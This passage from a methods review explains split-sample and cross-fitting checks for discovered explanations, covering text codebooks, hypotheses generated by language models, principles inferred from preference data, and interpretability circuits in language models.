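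Researchers also risk overfitting, because they try many codebooks before settling on one. Reading the texts to check the categories may not catch this, because people can easily justify a grouping that arose by chance.

### Discovering in one half and testing in the other

Egami and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Divide the texts at random, by default into equal halves, before cleaning or processing them.
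2. Develop the codebook on the first half, trying as many versions as necessary and reading texts to check them.
3. Fix the codebook, the name of each category and the plan for the analysis.
4. Apply the codebook to every text in the second half and estimate the effect there, once.

The final estimate excludes the first half. If the researchers revise the codebook after looking at the second half, both problems return. Even cleaning the texts can influence the results. *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions* uses the same kind of split because removing clutter, such as a school motto in a page header, takes a lot of trial and error.

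An earlier version of the paper, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018), describes three rounds of a survey experiment on immigration. Respondents read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. Some read that he had already served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and others read that he had never been in prison. All of them then explained what should happen to him. The researchers discovered the categories with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

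In the second round, they named the categories after three answers they expected: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they opened the second half of the data, they saw that some of the names didn't fit. Renaming the categories at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,000 new respondents. This time, two researchers named the categories independently and agreed on a final set before opening the second half.

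The last round had 11 categories. Respondents who read about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment. The others more often wrote that the man should be able to stay, or that the punishment should depend on the circumstances. The first two rounds gave similar results, although the categories were different.

In this design, researchers use the second half to test the codebook from the first half but not to discover another one, so they get the equivalent of transfer accuracy but no measure of agreement. Egami and colleagues accept that a different split might have led to different categories. They consider this normal in research, since two teams reading the same texts may also notice different things. Their position is reasonable if the aim is a valid estimate for one set of categories, but checking whether those categories are the natural ones requires a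 second codebook, discovered separately. The three immigration rounds come close to providing this, although the researchers compared them only informally.

The two parts of the data don't need to be equal in size if the design has no rival codebook. In a study of 113,424 complaints to an American consumer agency, Egami and colleagues used 10% for discovery and 90% for testing. More detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response from the company, and complaints about debt collectors were less likely to.

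### When the halves give different categories

With cross-fitting, the researchers could use all the texts and average the estimates from two codebooks. Averaging works well for rules that predict the same outcome. If one rule correctly predicts 72% of new cases and the other 76%, the average of 74% is the expected accuracy of picking one of the two rules at random for each case.

Discovered categories may have no outcome in common. Suppose the first half of the immigration answers yields a category called "deport him", and reading about the criminal record makes people 20 points more likely to write about it. What the average means depends on the category from the second half:

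| Category from the second half | Effect of the criminal record | Average with "deport him" |
|---|---|---|
| "Send him home" | +16 points | +18 points |
| "Let him stay" | −20 points | 0 |
| "The cost to taxpayers" | +4 points | +12 points |

In the first row, the average describes the effect on one idea, measured in two slightly different ways. In the second row, both halves show a large effect in the same direction, but the effects cancel out in the average because the categories are opposites. In the third row, 12 points is the expected effect on a category drawn at random from two unrelated ones, which is not a useful quantity.

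The researchers can avoid the worst of this by matching the categories before they see any effects and reporting those without a match separately. Even matched categories may not be on the same scale. Egami and colleagues give the example of measuring populism in American and British newspapers, where a score of 0.9 would mean different things because the two codebooks look for different words. They suggest comparing the direction of effects rather than their size, which is also sensible for two halves of one dataset. The researchers can also average a measure that has the same meaning for any codebook, such as how accurately the categories predict which version of the story a respondent read.

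### Averaging over many splits

When an average does answer a clear question, the researchers still need to know how precise it is. Fava proved a central limit theorem in November 2025 that gives the distribution of such averages in large samples. It covers four procedures, shown here for equal halves:

| Procedure | Variance of the estimate | Dependence on the luck of the split |
|---|---|---|
| One split, testing on one half | 2 | High |
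| Cross-fitting, testing on both halves | 1 | Medium |
| Ten splits, testing on one half each time | 1.1 | Low |
| Ten rounds of cross-fitting | 1 | Low |

A variance of 1 is what the researchers would get by testing a fixed rule on every case. With M random splits and a share π of the cases used for testing each time, the variance is

(1/π + M − 1) / M

For equal halves, this is 1 + 1/M, which stays above 1 however many splits there are. An analyst who treated 100 equal splits as independent would report a standard error about seven times too small. Even the two results from one round of cross-fitting are dependent, because every case helps fit one rule and test the other.

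The theorem can also be used to calculate how much a single split can mislead. Suppose testing on all the cases would put the effect 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the usual 5% level. A test on one half has a 41% larger standard error, and its estimate depends on which cases fall into that half. Even if every half produced the same rule, only about 35% of splits would give a significant result. Two researchers who each split the same data once would disagree on whether the effect is significant about 46% of the time. Fava recommends repeating cross-fitting as many times as computing power allows.

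The theorem requires independent cases from a single source and a measured quantity without too many extreme values. The fitted rule's results must also approach a limit as the data grow. They can approach it at any speed, and the limit doesn't have to be correct, so the theorem can cover complex learners such as neural networks.

This last condition can fail for discovered categories if two ways of grouping the answers are equally good, as two splits in a tree can be. When the halves give different categories, the researchers should therefore be cautious about the confidence interval as well as the categories.

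Researchers often want to know whether a fitted rule predicts better than a simple baseline, such as the average outcome. If the rule makes the same predictions as the baseline, the usual interval for the difference may also miss the true value more often than it should. Fava provides a separate test for this case, which accounts for how the results of different splits vary together.

### Testing hypotheses written by language models

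A language model can read a sample of texts and write a hypothesis about them in ordinary sentences. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to find out how changing a language model affects its behaviour. The original and changed models answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic. They split each group into a set for proposing hypotheses and a set for testing them, keeping all the answers to any one prompt in the same set.

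One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another then reads answers from the second set, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the hypothesis. A hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers also test it on prompts about other topics. They report the AUC (0.5 means guessing):

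| Change to the model | Hypotheses that passed | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to adopt a persona | 34.6 of 35 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | – | – |

These figures are for prompts based on personality traits. The zero in the last row suggests that the method doesn't report differences indiscriminately. When the researchers gave the models sentences to complete instead, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed for the Harry Potter model. Those hypotheses described a slight general loss of accuracy and detail. The model with ten edited facts also had an unexpected side effect. One of the facts concerned the capital of Albania, and the model tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics when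 answering unrelated prompts.

In the persona experiment, the researchers knew the true difference between the models, so they could check whether hypotheses that passed the test were correct. About a third of the hypotheses didn't describe the persona but still had an average AUC of 0.90. They typically described related traits, which were enough to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues therefore say that a hypothesis that passes may not accurately describe the cause.

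The source of a hypothesis can greatly affect its chances of holding up. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Some of their hypotheses came from a language model's summaries of the games. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. Movva and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders in 2025 to generate hypotheses about collections of text.

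To test a hypothesis, the researchers gave three language models two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The hypothesis passed if reading it significantly improved their accuracy. Three experts also rated how helpful the hypotheses seemed:

| Source | Passed the test | Rated helpful by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries | 21% (3 of 14) | 90% |
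| Single features | 45% (9 of 20) | 63% |
| Groups of related features | 90% (26 of 29) | 85% |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these were the least likely to pass. The test may have been unfair to them, since a passage of 250 tokens (fewer than 200 words) is too short to show a long-term strategy such as planning to attack an ally. The passages also came from the same collection of games as the hypotheses, so a test on new games might give lower pass rates for all three sources.

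New data can expose errors that two halves of one dataset share. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies 1,600 genuine and fake reviews of Chicago hotels. The word "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake, and a random split would probably confirm this in both halves, but the word can't be used to identify fake reviews of hotels in Houston. The researchers used language models to generate hypotheses that explain the predictive words. One was that fake reviews tend to name prominent places and brands, which could apply in any city. For hotels in three other cities, a classifier based on single words was right 74% of the time. Adding the hypotheses raised its accuracy to 78%, while using the hypotheses alone gave 72%.

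### What a prediction test misses about causes

A hypothesis can predict well on new texts without identifying the cause, just as a gene list can for new patients. Randomly assigning whole texts doesn't solve this. If researchers randomly assign candidates' biographies to voters, the biographies that mention military service may also differ in other ways. Egami and colleagues point out that researchers can then isolate the effect of military service only if the unmeasured differences are unrelated to it or don't influence voters.

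With a language model, researchers can change one detail of a prompt and run it again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that does this for thousands of unexpected behaviours. In one case, a model called Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

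In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrongly described the range as running from min to about max. For randomNum(10, 2), it gave 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. A held-out test could have shown that the mistake is common in programs with these names, but only the renaming shows that the names themselves matter, since such programs might also be longer or more complicated than others.

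For each behaviour, an AI agent typically tries 5 to 15 edits and writes an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues find these explanations often compelling, but they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth because many explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims seem plausible too, because they all come from edits the agent thought worth trying.

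Edits can also mislead. Some change several things at once, and the researchers removed about 10% of the claims for this reason. They removed roughly another 10% because the result didn't recur when an agent made the described edit again. Testing with edits also requires a system that can run again on a changed input, which rules out most historical data.

### Agreement that comes from prior expectations

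Language models can often guess an explanation without seeing the data. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had reported after examining a model's internal activity. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt. The reported cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The researchers gave two older models, whose training data predated the published explanations, only descriptions of the behaviours and asked for five possible causes. Each model made ten attempts at each behaviour. The reported cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 attempts and among the first three in 74.

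A split-sample check can mislead if the same language model writes a hypothesis from each half of the data. The two hypotheses may match because the model would have written much the same thing without any data. The model then behaves like the rigid learner that always returned the rule "long prompt". Keeping the halves separate doesn't help, because the shared information is in the model. Using a different model for each half may not help much if both were trained on similar text.

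The guesses in these four cases matched the reported causes, but expectations can also be wrong. Qu and colleagues asked a model called Haiku 4.5 to identify fake Chicago hotel reviews, with hypotheses it had written from different sources:

| Source of the hypotheses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 67% |
| The model's prior knowledge | 60% |
| A sample of 60 reviews | 63% |
| 30 predictive words found by a classifier | 70% |

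The model did worse when it used its prior assumptions about fake reviews than when it used no hypotheses. If it had relied on those assumptions in both halves of the data, the hypotheses from the two halves would have agreed but been unhelpful. Testing the hypotheses against the true labels reveals this problem, as does the blind test that Pope and colleagues use.

A simple control is to shuffle the labels within each half and have the model write its hypotheses again. Shuffling keeps the texts the same but removes any real link between them and the labels. Suppose the hypotheses from the two halves match in 80% of splits with the real labels and in 70% with shuffled ones. Taking the shuffled rate as chance agreement gives a corrected score of (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, so most of the apparent agreement comes from the model's prior tendencies or from the texts themselves.

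## Principles inferred from human preference data

Companies train language models on large numbers of human preferences, each a person's choice of the better of two AI answers to the same prompt. People rarely record the reasons for their choices, so it is hard to tell what the training will reward. Several methods therefore summarize thousands of choices as a short list of principles, such as "prefer the more concise answer".

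The list of principles is the explanation, but it is incomplete. Unlike a decision tree, which gives an answer for every case, the list leaves someone to decide how each principle applies to a particular pair of answers and which principle takes priority when they conflict.

### From choices to principles

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges answers by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and work back to the principles:

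1. Propose: show a language model one pair of answers and the human choice, and ask for rules that could explain it. Two prompts, one of which asks about bad traits, make the proposals more varied.
2. Cluster: convert each proposed principle into numbers that represent its meaning, and group similar ones.
3. Remove duplicates: keep one random principle from each group.
4. Test: for every comparison, ask the model which answer each principle favours, or whether it is irrelevant. Count how often this matches the human choice.
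5. Filter: discard principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. Rank the rest by correct minus incorrect matches and keep the top few, usually five.

To predict a new choice, a language model reads the whole list and both answers, then picks one.

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that the method relies heavily on the first step, in which the model guesses a general principle from a single pair. But when Findeis and colleagues left out the later testing and filtering steps in one experiment, accuracy fell from 66% to 41%.

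### Tests on new comparisons

Only some of the experiments tested the principles on comparisons that the method hadn't used to find them. The main ones used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people each judged. The researchers also reversed the human choices to see whether the method could find principles that the model would normally reject. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Choices | Comparisons for finding / testing | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy of the model without a list |
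|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 / 65 | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Reversed | 65 / 65 | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| Reversed, larger sample | 324 / 324 | 61.5% | 33.8% |

The list didn't help on the original choices, though the four-point gap amounts to fewer than three of the 65 comparisons. The model's own answers already match most of these preferences. The lists helped a lot on the reversed choices, but reversing the model's own answers would have scored 72.3% in the smaller test.

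In another experiment, the researchers inferred lists of principles from 100 comparisons about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on 1,000 new comparisons. The model predicted preferences better with the lists than without them, but the lists for one goal didn't work well for the other.

The remaining accuracy figures come from the same comparisons used to produce the lists, so they may partly reflect overfitting. They include 84–92% on artificial data with known principles, and 93% and 94% for two users who had made only 9 and 12 choices.

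### How much the lists vary

Findeis and colleagues ran the AlpacaEval experiment six times and published the best, median and worst lists by test accuracy. For the original choices, these included:

| Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Includes redundant information | Includes redundant information | Avoids spelling or grammatical errors |
| Provides more practical examples | Provides more practical examples | Maintains a neutral and informative tone |
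| Includes problem-solving and critical thinking | Is overly verbose and repetitive | Includes problem-solving and critical thinking |

Each full list has five principles. The best and median lists share two, which gives a Jaccard index of 2/8 = 0.25. The best and worst share one (0.11), and the median and worst share none. Principles favouring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of the six runs.

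This variation may have little to do with the data. The paper describes a new random split for each run, but the model without a list scored between 70.8% and 73.8% in all six runs. With fresh test sets of 65 comparisons, its scores would normally have a standard deviation of more than 5 points. The runs therefore probably shared most of their comparisons, and the lists differed mainly because of randomness in the model and in step 3. As with neural networks, repeated runs on each half would measure this randomness.

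No published study appears to have inferred principles from each half of a preference dataset and compared both the principles and their predictions. The closest is *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which ran a similar method five times on different samples from one preference dataset. Every run gave a different list of principles, but the standard deviation of the accuracy was below 0.4 points on each of four standard tests. The paper doesn't report how often the lists led to the same answers.

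Stable accuracy is weak evidence that the lists are equivalent, because a capable judge can do well with almost any sensible list. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared five earlier methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI, on up to 3,000 new comparisons per dataset. The methods' lists averaged from 3 to 26 principles, yet every method's average accuracy was between 67.5% and 68.7%. One method generated its criteria from a description of the task, without using the human choices, and scored 68.2%.

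### Two ways to apply one list

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) kept the principles fixed and varied only how they applied them. They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (choices by visitors to a public website) and PRISM (conversations about values and controversial topics, with participants from many backgrounds). For each dataset, they used six language models to find and apply 30 principles.

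The researchers applied each list of principles in two ways. In the usual method, a language-model judge read all the principles and picked an answer. In the other, the model decided which answer each principle favoured, and a majority vote determined the result. The researchers also tested refined principles, which they produced by discarding weak candidates early and having the model rewrite mediocre ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. The refined principles often included exceptions, such as preferring specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

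| On new comparisons | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |

If both methods choose each answer about half the time, Cohen's kappa is 0.47 for the original principles and 0.57 for the refined ones.

With the refined principles, the two methods are almost equally accurate but disagree on 21.6% of comparisons. The accuracy figures imply that only the judge is right on about 11% of all comparisons, and only the vote is right on about 10%.

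Majority voting also overfitted more. With the original principles, its accuracy fell from 69.5% on the training comparisons to 60.7% on new ones, while the judge's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. The researchers had chosen the 30 principles that together made the vote most accurate on the training data, so some of its accuracy on that data was luck.

Decision trees that combined the votes did worse still, at 58.0% with the original principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest that small trees count votes poorly. They prove that the number of leaves a tree needs to reproduce a majority vote exactly grows exponentially with the number of principles, reaching at least 16,384 for 29 principles.

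The meaning of a single principle depends on the model that interprets it. When two models both judged an original principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model gave the same judgement 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task, even with its randomness setting at zero.

### Separating the principles from their application

Suppose an analyst infers a list of principles from each half of the data, and the two lists lead to the same answer in 68% of new comparisons. The answers may differ in the rest because the lists contain different principles, or because the same principles were applied differently. Using one judge for both lists doesn't fully separate these explanations, because the judge may follow a clear list closely and fall back on its own preferences when a list is vague.

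The analyst can separate the two effects by crossing the halves with two ways of applying each list:

1. Find a list in each half, using the same model and settings, and fix both lists.
2. Collect a third set of comparisons, with or without human choices, that appears in neither half.
3. Apply both lists with the judge and with a majority vote, which gives four sets of predictions.
4. Run the judge again with the first list, and once with no list, as baselines.

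The following numbers are invented:

| What differs | Predictions compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| List | Judge with list 1, judge with list 2 | 88% |
| List | Vote with list 1, vote with list 2 | 66% |
| Application | Judge with list 1, vote with list 1 | 74% |
| Application | Judge with list 2, vote with list 2 | 72% |
| Both | Judge with list 1, vote with list 2 | 68% |
| Both | Vote with list 1, judge with list 2 | 70% |
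| Neither | Judge with list 1, run twice | 92% |
| Presence of a list | Judge with list 1, judge with no list | 85% |

Most of the 88% agreement between the halves comes from the judge, which gives nearly the same answers without any list. An analyst who used only the judge would overestimate how similar the two lists are, since 88% is close to the 92% that the judge achieves with itself. The majority vote relies more on the principles themselves, and its 66% agreement shows that the lists differ considerably. The 66% is more relevant for learning what people value, though someone who plans to use the judge to label more comparisons can rely on the 88%.

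The vote can also exaggerate agreement. In Clifford and colleagues' version, a tie goes to the first answer, and a comparison where no principle applies counts as a tie. Two unrelated lists will therefore agree on every comparison that neither covers. This could be common, because many of the original principles were very narrow. In one AlpacaEval run, half of the selected principles applied to at most 0.4% of the training comparisons. The analyst should therefore report agreement separately for comparisons where both lists produce a clear majority.

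### Different words for the same preference

Two lists of principles can share little wording but favour the same answers. "Is concise and to the point" and "avoids redundancy and repetition" will usually select the same answer, although a Jaccard index based on exact wording counts them as different.

A better way to compare the two lists uses the votes from step 4 of the original method. The analyst applies every principle from both lists to the same comparisons and pairs up principles that favour the same answers. Paired principles don't need to agree every time. If a model applying the same principle twice gives the same vote only about 80% of the time, two principles that agree 80% of the time are as similar as the measurement can show.

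Rewording a principle can also change how a model applies it. Roy and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each principle and had a model score the same 500 comparisons using each paraphrase. For principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, the average rank correlation between two paraphrases was only 0.54. Principles inferred from the two halves of a dataset could therefore express the same idea in different words and still lead to different predictions.

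Matching votes also don't prove that two principles mean the same thing. Longer answers usually contain more detail, so "is more verbose" and "gives more detail" will mostly agree on ordinary comparisons. As with long prompts and code in the company's failure records, the analyst has to construct cases that separate the two, such as a long, repetitive answer paired with a short one full of facts.

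Clifford and colleagues describe two lists of principles, each found by a different model from the same PRISM data. The lists don't look like rewordings of each other. One included showing understanding of the user's concern and considering personal relationships, while the other included inviting the user to say more and giving advice on managing cash flow. Their accuracy on new comparisons was 65.7% and 66.0%. Lists with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 32% to nearly 100% of the comparisons, so accuracy can't show whether they express the same preferences.

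### When the annotators disagree

A preference dataset usually combines choices from many people, the annotators, who may want different things. Findeis and colleagues looked at two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. They found a list for each group and applied it to both groups' choices:

| | Group A's choices | Group B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's list | 77% | 38% |
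| Group B's list | 50% | 61% |
| No list | 58% | 57% |

Group A's lists favoured concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detail. Group A's list correctly predicted 38% of Group B's choices, which is worse than guessing. However, the researchers kept only the choices in which Group A preferred one particular model and Group B rejected another, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the people.

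How the analyst splits preference data affects what the check can reveal. In an invented dataset, 22 annotators make 50 choices each. Thirteen always prefer the more concise answer, and nine always prefer the more detailed one. If the analyst splits the 1,100 choices at random, both halves will almost certainly yield the rule "prefer the more concise answer". The rule from one half will be right for about 59% of the choices in the other, because it is always right for 13 annotators and always wrong for the other nine. That result could be mistaken for a weak preference that all 22 share.

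If the analyst splits the data by annotator, with 11 in each half, the halves will give opposite principles in 39% of splits, because one half happens to contain more people who like detail. Splitting by annotator shows whether a principle is likely to hold for new people, while splitting by choice shows whether it holds for more choices by the same people. With either split, calculating the accuracy separately for each annotator would show that the annotators fall into two groups with opposing preferences.

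Real differences between people are usually less extreme. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how much people differ in the features they reward in AI answers. The variation was clearly above zero for coherence and for similarity to the person's self-description. The estimates for caution and density of information were too uncertain to tell whether people differed.

Preferences can also differ between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that annotators favoured politer answers in PRISM and MultiPref, but hardly at all in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues found one principle that reversed direction. Choosing the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. If an analyst pooled these two datasets and split them at random, both halves would contain the same mixture,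 and the principles inferred from each half could agree without describing either group of annotators well.

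## Circuits and features found inside language models

A *circuit* is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Earlier parts are connected to later parts, which can use their output. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 of these connections, or *edges*. A circuit for one behaviour might include 200 of them.

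The circuit is the explanation, and the data are the prompts that researchers use to find it. The network stays fixed. In a split-sample check, researchers find one circuit from each half of the prompts and compare the edges of the two circuits.

### How researchers choose the edges

Suppose the behaviour is to complete "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna". This is an example of *indirect object identification*, a standard test task. Researchers score an edge as follows:

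1. Run the network on the normal prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Anna" to "Tom".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with other names that remove the clue, and record the signal on every edge.
3. Run the normal prompt again, but give one edge its signal from the corrupted run. The change in the preference is that edge's score for this prompt.
4. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts. Keep the edges above a cut-off, or a fixed number of top edges.

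Computing exact scores requires a separate run for every edge and prompt, so researchers usually estimate them with *edge attribution patching* (EAP). EAP multiplies the change in an edge's signal by how sensitive the output is to that signal.

An edge's score varies a lot between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the edge's score.

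Errors of this size matter when several edges lie close to the cut-off. In this invented example, the circuit keeps the top three edges:

| Edge | Average score, first half | Average score, second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90** | **0.91** |
| B | **0.52** | 0.48 |
| C | **0.50** | 0.47 |
| D | 0.48 | **0.51** |
| E | 0.47 | **0.52** |
| F | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The scores from the two halves have a correlation of 0.99, but the circuits share only edge A, so their Jaccard index is 1/5 = 0.2. Gene lists made with a sharp cut-off have the same problem.

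### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits found in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 change when the prompts change. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than one already given. The researchers found a circuit from each of 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, and also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same general kind.

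| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

*Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. It corresponds to transfer accuracy, but uses the network's answers instead of the true outcomes. An error of 0.440 is high, so many of these circuits would be poor explanations even if they were stable.

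The researchers suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges at an index of 0.8 and 72% at 0.561. The researchers stress that the threshold is tentative. It doesn't account for circuit size, so two random circuits that each kept 90% of a network's edges would pass with an index of 0.82.

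It is surprising that bootstrap samples gave less similar circuits than new data did. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, and suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But new datasets contain sampling noise too. Two bootstrap samples have prompts in common, which makes their averages more alike, but each also repeats some prompts, which makes the averages noisier. For an average score these effects cancel out. If σ is the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts, and the original dataset has n prompts, the typical gap between two averages is:

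| Source of the two samples | Prompts in each | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | n draws, about 63% of the original prompts | 1.41 σ/√n |
| Two new datasets | n | 1.41 σ/√n |
| Two separate halves | n/2 | 2 σ/√n |

Something other than sampling noise must therefore account for part of the difference. The new datasets might have been larger, which would make circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that the stability of circuits in image models rises steadily with the number of examples. Paraphrased datasets may also keep the same names or years, so they are not independent samples.

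The averages may also cover different tasks. The researchers didn't paraphrase the verb prompts, and circuits for that task had errors of around 0.75 in one of the Llama models, compared with about 0.2 for most of the year-completion circuits. Leaving out the verb task would by itself lower the average error.

The last row of the table suggests that a split-sample check on the same prompts would give an even lower figure than 0.561.

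### Circuits from two separate halves

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a real split-sample check. They studied language models that grade texts from 1 to 5, and looked for the edges that produce the grade. For each task they had between 145 and 189 pairs of prompts, which they split in half at random ten times. They kept the top 100 edges from each half. These are some of the average Jaccard indices:

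| Model | Is the sentence grammatical? | Do two sentences mean the same? | How positive is the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Random sets of edges scored below 0.07, so all the results are well above chance. Some of the low scores are due to small samples. With 500 pairs of reviews, Gemma-3-12B's score rose from 0.22 to 0.47.

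The researchers think that Gemma-3-27B has several equivalent routes for the same judgement, and that each half of the data picks out different ones. As evidence, they report that its grammar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.65 when compared by attention heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. But a network has far fewer of these components than edges, so chance overlap is also higher. Testing whether the circuits can replace each other would give better evidence.

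The two halves can also agree because all the prompts share the same wording. Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as switching to the other half of the data. Renaming labels as well, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", typically lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 points. Both halves used the same labels, so comparing them could not have revealed that part of the circuit depended on those labels. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends finding a separate circuit for each prompt template, because different templates activate distinct circuits. It also introduces CEAP, a way of scoring edges that gave more similar circuits across samples of 1,000 prompts than a common version of EAP, and was about as faithful to the network.

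### Different edges with the same effect

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, just as gene lists with no genes in common can predict equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple copying task, in which the model has to continue a prompt like "A B C D … A B C" with D. They used common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

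Circuits from common and rare tokens had different edges, but this may not mean that the network handles them by different mechanisms, because the edges found with one kind of token also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small networks that used two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

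They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also warn against the common practice of testing a circuit with every outgoing edge of its components included, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

High overlap can also mislead if a method returns much the same circuit for any task. Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They found a circuit for each prompt and kept the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. With EAP-IG, the common version of EAP, these shared components made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit. But removing another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of only 0.7 points. Most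 of the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

The result was the opposite for individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's neurons, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit.

Random edges are too easy a baseline for a split-sample check. The overlap between the circuits found on the two halves should also exceed the overlap between circuits for different tasks, which averaged 0.56 for components in Li and Subramani's EAP-IG results.

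### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a method that guarantees some stability when the dataset changes slightly. It works with any way of finding circuits:

1. Make 1,000 random versions of the dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Find a circuit from each version.
3. For each edge or neuron, estimate the share of versions whose circuit contains it. Include it if the share is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share is reliably below 1 − τ.
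4. Abstain on everything in between. The final circuit leaves these parts out.

The guarantee holds for up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The chance that the random deletions remove every edited example is at least pʳ, and the remaining data are then the same as they would have been without the edits. The edits can therefore change an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above τ − (1 − pʳ), and the formula gives the largest r for which this is at least one half.

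| Share of examples deleted (p) | Edits covered (r) with τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 59 |

With the default settings for image models (first row), the guarantee covers a single edit. Covering more edits requires finding circuits from much less data.

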